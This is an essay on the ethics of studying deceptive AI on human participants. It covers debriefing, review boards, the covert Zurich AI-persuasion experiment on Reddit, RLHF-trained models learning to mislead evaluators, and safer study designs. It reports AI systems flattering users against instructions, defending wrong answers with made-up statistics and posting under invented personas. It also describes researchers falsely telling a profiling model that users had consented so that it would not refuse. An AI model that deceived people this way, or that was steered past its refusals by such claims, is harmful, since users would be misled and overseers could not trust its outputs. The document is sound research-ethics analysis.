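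People can also see a message without taking it in. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot intended to persuade them, and only 79.1% of these participants correctly recalled this later. The disclosure reduced persuasion by an average of 6.66 points across everyone assigned to see it, and by an estimated 8.57 points among those who took it in. The larger figure is useful for improving a message, but the average across everyone is the right measure for a debriefing, because researchers are responsible for everyone they misled.

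The most worrying dropouts are participants who leave after reading the false answer but before the debriefing. Some will close the page without using an exit button. Researchers can reduce this risk by placing the false answer as late as possible and the debriefing soon after it. Before the deception starts, they can also arrange a way to contact participants later, because someone who has already left is unlikely to provide an email address.

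Participants who drop out before the follow-up have read the debriefing, but researchers don't know whether its effect lasted. Only about 37% of the people who completed Greene and Murphy's first survey ended up in the follow-up analysis. At that rate, researchers would need to start with about 1,670 people per group to end with 610.

A larger sample doesn't help if the people who return differ from those who don't. Costello and colleagues found that similar numbers dropped out whether the chatbot had argued for or against the theory, which is reassuring, but the two groups could still have lost different kinds of people, such as angry participants in one and bored ones in the other. Researchers can compare the first-day ratings of returning and missing participants, and then recalculate the result assuming that the debriefing did nothing for anyone missing. If the deception raised belief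 by 30 points and 10% of the debriefed group is missing, those people alone could account for an average residual effect of 3 points, which is the whole margin.

When people can only be reached by email, the wording matters too. McCambridge and colleagues used the subject line "Tertiary Student Health Project - Information for Participants", and the opening lines didn't reveal that the study had misled anyone. They suggest that a more direct message might get more people to read the debriefing. In the filter study, the subject line could be "Correction: the water filter passed its inspection", which would give the main fact even to people who never open the email.

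## Which deceptive AI behaviours can be tested on people?

Researchers who can show that their correction works have a good case for telling people one false claim about a water filter in an invented town. They would find it much harder to justify a chatbot that gives false medical advice, or one that spends two months steering someone's political views. In those studies, participants may act before the correction reaches them, or pick up claims the researchers don't know about.

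### What makes a deception hard to approve?

The harm a false belief could do matters most under the rules, because American review boards can alter consent only for minimal-risk studies. A false belief about the best time of day to exercise does almost no harm, but one about a dose of medicine could kill someone, even if the debriefing corrected nearly everyone else.

People may also act on a false belief before anyone corrects it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions and gave money after talking to an AI. If an AI had lied to get those signatures, a debriefing could change people's minds without taking their names off the petition. Researchers could hold the signatures back until participants had read the debriefing and confirmed that they still wanted to sign, but they can't hold back a vote someone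 has already cast or a pill someone has already taken.

A third difficulty is knowing what to correct. Researchers can write a single false answer in advance, but a chatbot generates its replies during the conversation. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation from a trial of a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The agent was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. People who used it ended up less committed to their career plans than people who did the same programme as a written survey, and those it pressed hardest for a decision ended up the most doubtful. Although this agent was meant to help, a board that read only its instructions would have had a poor idea of what participants would experience. The same would be true of a chatbot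 instructed to deceive.

People can't guard against covert delivery or refuse it, but ethics boards do allow it on a small scale. For *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a university ethics committee approved an experiment in which a chatbot argued against the views of 24 people while secretly adapting to their bodily reactions. The secret lasted for two of the four conversations. Before the third, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size from their headset. Everyone got a debriefing at the end.

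Most of these problems get worse the longer a deception lasts. Over several weeks, a participant hears more claims and has more chances to act on them. A debriefing at the end comes too late to affect those decisions, but debriefing participants sooner would end the experiment. Even a single conversation can affect people for weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation on people's political opinions remained a month later.

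Some participants are also easier to harm than others. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children. Adults who rely on a chatbot for company may need similar protection, but researchers recruiting online may not know which participants do.

Lastly, a falsehood can reach people who never joined the study. On a public forum, many people may read a reply addressed to one person. These readers have not consented, and the researchers have no list of their names.

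### From one false answer to a trusted companion

The table applies these considerations to six behaviours. It is an unofficial judgement based on the rules and on the kinds of study researchers have managed to run.

| Behaviour | Main obstacles | A version that a board might approve |
|---|---|---|
| One false answer | Few, if the stakes are low | A false claim about an invented town |
| Paltering | People draw different conclusions from the same true statements | One misleading omission with a known answer |
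| Flattery that confirms errors | Each person makes different errors | Agreement with wrong answers in a quiz |
| False medical or voting advice | High stakes, action before correction | A minor health claim, corrected within minutes |
| Weeks of covert steering | Duration, secrecy, claims that nobody can list beforehand | Arguments about one policy, with every conversation saved |
| Exploiting a companion relationship | Vulnerability, attachment, duration | A short chat with a friendly but unfamiliar chatbot |

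Review boards may approve paltering (misleading people with true statements) too easily, because a reviewer who checks a script for false statements will find none. Boards could avoid this by asking researchers what they expect participants to believe afterwards, as well as what the AI will say.

With flattery, the participant supplies the false belief and the AI strengthens it. A debriefing that only undid the AI's effect would still leave the participant wrong, so researchers should also correct the original mistake. They can do this reliably in a quiz, where they know all the answers, but not in an open conversation about someone's marriage or business plan.

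The Russian newspaper Век (*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026) reported an experiment in which a chatbot called Aida gave false health advice to 477 adults. People accepted the advice more confidently when the chatbot had a chatty, humanlike style, and only about half of them checked the facts. Whether a study like this is acceptable depends on the claim. Someone who believes for ten minutes that spinach is an exceptional source of iron, as in Sen and Lee's experiment, is in no danger, but someone who believes that they can stop taking their blood thinner might be in danger if they close the page before the debriefing.

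Voting is similar. The Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* describes experiments in which chatbots argued for election candidates and measurably changed voters' choices. Some chatbots made many more inaccurate claims than others. Researchers can therefore study political persuasion around real elections and correct a false claim about a candidate before polling day. A false polling date is riskier to test, because a participant who misses the debriefing and turns up a day late can't vote.

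Exploiting a companion relationship is the hardest of the six to test. Researchers would have to encourage an attachment and then abuse it, or interfere with one that already exists. The debriefing could also do harm by telling a lonely person that their confidant had been working against them. Sen and Lee avoided these problems by using a friendly chatbot that participants had only just met, but this leaves out the months of attachment that might make a companion's lies effective.

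### Forbidden, refused or avoided

The rules are less restrictive than the table might suggest, because they don't list forbidden topics or AI behaviours. An American board could approve a study in which a chatbot covertly argues about politics if the board judged the risk to be minimal and the study met the other conditions for altering consent.

It is harder to find out what boards tend to refuse, because rejected studies don't produce papers. Published studies show some of what boards allow. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments that Yale's committee deemed exempt. They involved 19,145 people and compared the persuasiveness of seven leading models with that of campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes a study in which a chatbot posing as a human argued for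 an immigration policy, and the researchers asked people about the policy again five weeks later. Boards don't seem to reject a study just because it involves politics, a false identity or a delayed follow-up. But neither study combined covert arguments and deliberate falsehoods with weeks of exposure.

Researchers also avoid some deceptions voluntarily. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that tested whether people respond differently to an AI than to a person. Participants thought they were talking to one or the other, but an AI wrote all the replies. One topic was whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. The topic was a considerate choice because changing when you exercise is harmless. But people may argue much harder about abortion or their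 children's vaccinations, so the result may not carry over to those topics.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents talked with people. The researchers added an instruction telling the agents not to manipulate, deceive or threaten anyone, for example by claiming that a celebrity held a position the celebrity did not hold. The study was not about deception, and the instruction protects participants well, but an experiment that includes it can't show what the same agents would do to people without it.

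### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested a much harder case on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users, without the consent of the people involved. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

In April 2024, the researchers applied to the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project was about using AI to reduce polarisation in political discussion, and one of its four studies would use AI agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's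 rules. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said these recommendations were not legally binding.

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers did not tell the forum's users or ask for their consent, and they broke its rule against AI-generated comments. They said they had used 13 accounts, heise online reported in *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the system worked:

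1. A model filtered out posts that required recent knowledge.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply: generic, personalised, or written in the style of past comments that had won deltas.
3. For personalised replies, another model read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. AI models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
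5. An account posted the winner after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

The researchers falsely told the profiling model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably did this to stop the model from refusing.

In *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, 404 Media found more than 1,700 AI comments, some of which relied on invented lives. One was written as a male survivor of statutory rape who described being targeted at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another was written as a Black man who criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. A third was written as someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter and had seen "firsthand" how talk of men against women hurts the most vulnerable.

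The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. The researchers contacted them and described this as a disclosure step in the study. Users found out on 26 April, when the moderators published a long post that listed the accounts. Someone who had thanked a fictitious person in November for changing their mind would have waited about five months to learn the truth.

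The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes this reply and several critics. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director at a Cornell University laboratory, feared that people would no longer trust the forum enough to debate there.

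Reddit banned the accounts, removed their comments and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised to the community, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Removing the comments kept new readers from being misled but did not help people who had already read them.

The university promised an investigation, which does not seem to have led to a published report. It also said that the committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The committee's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), has strict rules on deception. Researchers must debrief people immediately after collecting the data and get their written consent to use any data collected covertly. But the guide, dated five months after the scandal,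 does not mention online communities or their moderators. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) still asks researchers to assess their own studies to decide whether they need to apply to the committee.

### How good was the researchers' defence?

The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views. They also said they had checked every comment to make sure it was not harmful. In their draft, they added that most persuasion experiments use paid participants who know researchers are observing them, so the results may not reflect how people change their minds in ordinary life.

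The bioethicist Samia Hurst accepts that research without consent can be justified under certain conditions, which she sets out in an interview with the Swiss magazine Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must tell people what happened and why as soon as possible afterwards, and let them withdraw their data. To study a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as they would need a school's permission to study its pupils.

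The study fell short on several of these conditions. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took it out of the low-risk category. The researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission without giving up secrecy, because the moderators could have kept the timing and accounts from users. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. They might have refused, but that would have been a reason to run the study elsewhere.

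People who ask for counterarguments have not agreed to hear invented testimony either. Readers can check the logic of an argument about teachers' pay, but they can't check what a shelter worker claims to have seen and usually take it on trust. The manual review also offers little reassurance, since a researcher evidently read and approved the story about statutory rape.

Hurst admits that a committee might not have predicted those personas. The study also changed after review. The moderators said, in a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, that the committee had authorised arguments based on values and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, calls this a clear violation of ethical oversight. The committee's 2025 guide could allow a similar problem. Researchers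 with approval for a group of studies need to apply again only if a change turns a "no" on their checklist into a "yes", and they judge this themselves.

Personalised replies won a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8% and those in the forum's own style 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human comments. Profiling people without their knowledge therefore made little or no detectable difference to the success rate, though the researchers could not have known that in advance.

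The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The AI posted the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes every direct reply, however offhand. The researchers also dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. A delta shows that someone acknowledged a good argument, but not how far their belief moved or whether the change lasted, so a field experiment can measure belief less well than a survey even when it is more realistic.

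### How AI laboratories have tested persuasion

The moderators contrasted the Zurich study with one by OpenAI, which used a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were. That approach did not expose unwitting users to AI replies, but it could not show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI on people directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of them from the institute, reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Participants took a real and irreversible action, but few would have had reason to regret it, because the money went to the charity Save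 the Children. If the team had used the same method to raise money for a fake charity, it would have learned more about fraud, but participants would have had much stronger grounds for complaint.

Neither study mainly measured deception. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. A high score for persuasion therefore does not show how well a model would deceive people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage largely to how quickly it supplies information, which would help an honest chatbot too. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested manipulation on 233 people making financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to resolve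 a conflict.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert steering for twice as long as most follow-ups last. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

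Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be somewhat smaller or larger than estimated. If the three groups were the same size and people's attitudes before and after were correlated at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10. Even at 0.10, eight weeks of covert arguments would have had little more than a quarter of the effect of one open conversation.

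Timing can't easily explain the difference. The effect of an open conversation is probably largest just afterwards, whereas some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old. But even if the open conversation's effect faded to about 40% of its initial size after a month, as it did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect.

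Unlike the people in the Zurich experiment, participants in this study used a chatbot that the researchers had assigned to them, and its covert arguments concerned one policy. The comparison group used the same chatbot without the covert instructions, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the arguments. In a setup like this, researchers can save each conversation and show participants afterwards where the chatbot argued with them, whereas the Zurich researchers could not identify everyone who had read the replies on Reddit.

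Covert steering this weak would also be a poor test of debriefing, because there would be almost no change in opinion to undo. Researchers would still owe the covert group an explanation, because eight weeks of secret attempts to persuade them could upset even people whose opinions never changed.

### Do approved studies understate the danger or overstate it?

Ethics review makes debriefing look more effective than it would be for AI deception in general, because boards are more likely to approve deceptions that researchers can easily correct. Suppose that debriefing removes 90% of the effect of short factual lies and 40% of the effect of long manipulative relationships. If researchers can test only the lies, every published study will find that debriefing works well. The 90% figure would be accurate for the lies but more than twice the true figure for a manipulative AI companion.

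It is less clear whether approval raises or lowers estimates of how strongly AI can mislead people. Experiments leave out the repeated contact, attachment and fear that could make a deception more powerful, which suggests that they understate the worst cases. But people may change their minds more easily about mild topics, because they have little invested in them. Experiments also ensure that participants read the AI's arguments, which people may not do in ordinary life.

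Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. If one user in 20 chose to have such a conversation, and it moved those users by 21 percentage points, the average effect across all users would be about 1 point, no larger than the covert effect in the study.

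In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader version of the argument. Political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to AI that out-persuades experts, so its effects should be visible outside experiments, and Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are. This is a reason to doubt predictions of mass persuasion, but it is weaker evidence against covert influence, which is hard to notice when it works. According to the Zurich researchers' draft, nobody on the forum raised the concern that AI had written the experiment's comments. Reddit says it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, but users who awarded deltas to those accounts did not know that.

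The argument about exposure also depends on people rarely discussing the topic. That is plausible for an economic policy on which they already have a view, but much less so for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has raised the topic themselves, may have no opinion, and is likely to act on the answer that day. We can't infer much about what one false answer would do to that person from eight weeks of weak political persuasion, and no board should let researchers give one to find out.

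## What can be learned without leaving anyone misled?

Researchers can often study deceptive AI without giving anyone a false belief they might later act on. They can ask about things invented for the study, warn participants that the AI may mislead them, or keep to trivial subjects. They can also correct mistakes people already make, study existing conversations, or use LLMs in place of participants. All of these designs give up some realism, and most still require debriefing.

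### Invented facts and reading tests

Outside the study, nobody can act on a false belief about an invented town. If researchers say from the start that the town is invented, they have almost nothing to correct afterwards. Reading tests offer similar protection, because participants judge an AI's answers to questions about a passage, and the passage shows which answers are right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reading test and a programming test to study misleading behaviour that nobody had asked the AI for. The behaviour came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A second model, trained to imitate human raters, usually does most of the rating. The first model can raise its score by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more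 convincing.

The team compared small models before and after this training. In the reading test, the models chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of a model they were judging.

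| Test and source of the ratings used in training | Change in answers accepted | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple checks in place of a human | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

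The training barely improved the models' accuracy. In one version of the reading test, people judging the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models' mistakes misled people far less, so the problem seems to be the flawed ratings rather than the training method.

Participants had three minutes with passages that most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read, so the result shows how well a bad argument works on people who can't check it properly. Ordinary chatbot users have more time, but nobody pays them to find errors, so they could be easier or harder to mislead. The models were also very small by today's standards. The figures are good evidence that models can mislead people this way, but they don't show how often current chatbots do.

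Studies in which researchers tell an AI to lie may miss this kind of deception. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had scored 99.3%, compared with 50% for chance, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than chance on the programs from their own model.

The evaluators knew that some answers were wrong, so the researchers had no deception to reveal afterward. But when a passage is about the real world, evaluators may still leave with false beliefs about it. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Researchers should therefore tell people the right answers at the end or choose passages from fiction.

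### Warning people in advance

Under authorised deception, participants agree in advance that a study may mislead them. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) suggested telling participants on the consent form that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". Participants would also read that an ethics committee has checked the description of the major risks, and that the researchers will explain everything at the end.

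This wording could make people suspicious and change how they behave. Martin and Katz, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested it on 40 adults, half of whom saw it. Everyone tried two identical moisturising creams, one presented as a painkiller and the other as a control. For several rounds, the researchers secretly applied less heat to the skin under the fake painkiller so that it seemed to work. They then applied the same heat under both creams.

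People who had read the warning rated the pain 1.05 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 with the fake painkiller, while people who had not read it rated the pain 1.40 points lower. Nine of the 20 warned participants wondered whether the drug was real, as did seven of the 20 others. Nobody in either group declined to take part or withdrew their data.

The placebo effect clearly survived the warning, but the study was too small to show whether it shrank. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 1.6 points to an increase of 0.9. To show that the warning changes the effect by less than a fifth (0.28 points), researchers would need about

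*n* = 2 × 1.95² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.28² ≈ 830

people in each group.

Miller and colleagues describe two older experiments that also found no difference. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks. Students who had read that some experiments use deception were just as anxious as the others. In 1986, Wiener and Erker gave 68 psychology students the transcript of a rape trial and misinformed some of them about the verdict. A warning that they might be "purposefully misinformed" did not change how the students assigned responsibility. But as Miller and colleagues point out, psychology students may expect deception anyway, so the warnings may have given them little new information.

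The evidence on whether people want a warning is mixed. In Martin and Katz's study, 13 of the 20 warned participants clearly preferred having been told, and several said they would have felt angry or cheated otherwise. Only three of the 20 unwarned participants wished they had been told. People may approve of whatever they experienced, or the unwarned participants may have been too polite to complain to the person who had just deceived them.

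Even if a warning deters people from taking part, that doesn't justify leaving it out. Miller and colleagues argue that a drop in recruitment would show that eligible people don't want to be deceived, which makes it harder to defend deceiving them without notice.

In AI studies, the warning probably has to be vague, because precise flags like those Smith and colleagues used remove most of the influence that researchers want to measure. A general warning can leave people open to persuasion, as it did in Jones and colleagues' study. Wegner and colleagues' experiment on feedback that people knew was false also supports this. Authorised deception is therefore suitable for studying false answers, hidden incentives and misleading personas, as long as the harm is small.

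Few researchers seem to use authorised deception. Of the misinformation papers that Greene and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 1% reported warning people about misinformation. Shen and colleagues say they treated their chatbot study as authorised deception, but their ethics statement describes consent to the procedures and a full debriefing and does not mention a warning.

Warning participants that they will be misled does not reduce researchers' duty to debrief them, because consent to be misled for 20 minutes does not extend to leaving the study with false beliefs.

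### Keeping the stakes low

Researchers can study a chatbot that steers an ordinary conversation if the topic is harmless, because a participant who misses the debriefing loses little. Deciding what counts as harmless is difficult. Shen and colleagues excluded self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion, but their participants could still discuss loneliness or whether to start investing, and the chatbot might promote risky investments.

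People's ratings moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100, counting shifts in either direction. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence because it includes ordinary noise in people's answers. But even a small push towards risky investments could cost someone money, so these participants needed the full debriefing they received. A safer topic would be whether penalty shootouts should decide football matches.

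Researchers can also control the supposed source of a false claim. Greene and colleagues warn that people may keep believing the claim after the debriefing if they trust that source more than they trust the researchers. A trivial claim is therefore easier to correct if it is attributed to an invented website than to a newspaper the participant reads every day.

People may respond differently when a topic matters to them, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may understate manipulation in more serious situations. Researchers could test several topics of increasing importance, from football to exercise to household budgets, to see whether the chatbot's influence rises or falls. The trend would give them some basis for guessing about medical advice, although it might not continue that far.

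### Starting with mistakes people already make

Researchers can study how people respond to correction without planting a false belief first. Some people already think, for example, that the black box on a plane is black. Researchers can recruit them, randomly choose half to talk to an accurate AI about flight recorders, and have the others talk about something else. After measuring everyone's beliefs, they give the second group the correction too.

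The experiments that followed the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk used a version of this design. When Costello and colleagues' chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, belief in them fell by 12 points, which gives an idea of the possible effect. A cleaner study would not let the chatbot invent evidence.

This design is best for comparing corrections, such as a conversation and a fact sheet, or for finding out how long a correction lasts. It can also measure the harm an AI does by staying silent. Suppose one assistant corrects a false belief when a user mentions it, and another politely moves on. The difference in users' beliefs afterwards measures this harm, and neither assistant has told them anything false.

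Random assignment is essential because regression to the mean would lower the belief ratings of people recruited for strongly holding a false belief, even without a correction.

Delaying the control group's correction by an hour is acceptable if the false belief is about the colour of a flight recorder, but not if it is about whether two medicines are dangerous together. The design also can't show how readily an AI creates a false belief. A belief someone has held for years may be harder to correct than one formed in a conversation ten minutes ago, so a correction that fails in this design might still work as a debriefing.

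### Reading real conversations

Records of real conversations show what AI does to people outside experiments, including things no ethics board would let researchers arrange. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, for example, examined such records and found that a career-advice agent had flattered people although nobody had told it to.

Wen and colleagues used existing records differently. For one version of their reading test, they trained the rating model on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a question, see answers from two models and pick the better one. The model trained to score well with this rating model became more convincing without becoming noticeably more accurate. The records reflected what people like in an answer, including some of what misleads them.

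A record of a conversation with an AI contains the AI's words but not what the reader came to believe. A user who replies "thanks, that helps" may be convinced or just polite. People also choose what to ask, so researchers can't tell from these records whether a flattering AI made someone overconfident or whether overconfident people prefer a flattering AI.

Consent is difficult because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers. Someone who accepted a company's terms of service may not expect a researcher to read these conversations. Details such as a rare illness and a small town can identify a person even after names are deleted. The conversation may also contain the secrets of a friend who never consented.

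Researchers who only read records have deceived nobody, so they owe no dehoaxing in the usual sense. But they may discover that an AI gave someone dangerous advice. They can't warn that person unless they keep contact details, which would make a leak more damaging. Asking people to donate particular conversations would be safer. Researchers could ask donors what they concluded from the AI's answers and correct any mistakes before the donors leave. Donors will probably hold back their most embarrassing conversations, which may include some of the worst deception.

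### Replacing participants with LLMs

A simulated participant needs no debriefing. Researchers describe a person to an LLM, show it the deceptive text and ask what that person would believe after reading it. If the answers were accurate, researchers could test even lethal medical advice this way.

A good model can come close to predicting people's average reactions to short texts. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated political headlines with or without an AI label about the headlines' accuracy. They calculated how much the labels changed ratings for 63 combinations of headline, label and political group. The changes GPT-5.2 predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.86. But Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, greatly exaggerated the labels' overall effect. The labels accounted for about 17% of the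 variation in its ratings, compared with 0.3% in people's.

Individuals are harder to predict. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions of belief change were typically off by about 20 points out of 100, only slightly better than the error of about 22 from guessing the average change for everyone. GPT-4o also had access to what the real person had said to the chatbot, which a simulation would lack.

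Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six LLMs with 391 people in the UK. The participants gave their opinions on three topics, read Reddit comments about each, and gave their opinions again on a five-point scale. Each LLM received a participant's first opinion, personal details and the same comments, and predicted the second opinion. Five of the six showed no detectable bias in either direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that test. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 points, but its individual predictions were off by an average of 0.82 points.

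The models also changed their minds more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to people's rankings. When they also had to guess the participants' first opinions, all six models failed. Personal details such as age, education and personality did not reliably help.

This matters most for long conversations. If a simulated person's belief is wrong after the first exchange, the second exchange starts from that wrong belief, and the errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

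Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to build a better simulated participant for conversations. They asked people how strongly they believed a claim after every message from a persuasive AI. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then went partway back. Their simulation estimates how strongly the simulated person believes the claim and several related ones, and updates these estimates after each message. An LLM then writes the simulated person's reply.

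Another LLM scored conversations out of 100 for how human they looked. Real people scored 80.0, the new simulation 81.3 and an ordinary LLM playing a participant 64.7. The new simulation seems to be an improvement, but its score, though higher than that of real people, measures only how human the conversations looked. A simulated participant can sound human and still respond to a deception quite differently from a person, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

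Simulations could also make a debriefing look more effective than it is. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared LLMs with 1,571 people from three surveys on misinformation. Among the real people, belief in a false claim correlated with willingness to share it at 0.34 to 0.61. The LLMs overstated this link. In a simulated study, a debriefing that reduced belief might therefore seem to stop people from sharing the claim, when real people would still pass it on as a joke.

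Researchers can check a simulation only by comparing it with human data. They can collect that data on headlines and football, but not on false advice about blood thinners or a year with a manipulative companion. Simulations are therefore hardest to trust for the deceptions that researchers can't test on people. For now, they are more useful for rehearsing a study, such as checking whether a false answer is confusing or a debriefing has left out a claim.

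### The least harmful design for three behaviours

To study how people respond to a single false answer, researchers can invent a town and tell participants it is fictional. Participants read about the town and ask an AI about its water filter, knowing that some of the AI's answers are wrong. This shows how often people accept a false answer when they are looking for errors. To study people who aren't looking for errors, researchers can use authorised deception, replacing the warning about wrong answers with a general notice that the study may mislead participants. In both versions, researchers give the right answer at the end.

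A reading test can also measure the effect of paltering. Everyone receives a long report stating that the filter did not pass an inspection in June and, several pages later, that the inspector had postponed the visit and the filter passed in July. The AI quotes only the first statement to half the participants and both statements to the rest. The effect of the omission is the difference between the two groups in how many people conclude that the filter failed.

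Wen and colleagues' models did something similar when they supported wrong answers with selected fragments of a passage, which caused problems even for evaluators who checked the quotations. In the filter study, the debriefing only has to show people the statement the AI left out. But the study may understate the danger of paltering, because in ordinary life people often have no report to check.

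Exposing people to more flattery over a long period is hard to do ethically, but researchers can try reducing the flattery people already get. They could recruit people who already use a chatbot and are willing to share their conversations for two months. Half would keep the ordinary version, and half would get one instructed to point out mistakes. Participants would know about both versions, and none would get a more flattering chatbot than the one they already had.

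The conversations would show how often each version agreed with something false. Regular quizzes on the subjects people had discussed would show whether the franker version left them better informed, and how much they overestimated what they knew. Researchers would correct dangerous mistakes in both groups as soon as they found them, and any remaining mistakes at the end. The study would measure the harm from flattery by today's chatbots, but not the harm that a chatbot designed to flatter people as much as possible could do.
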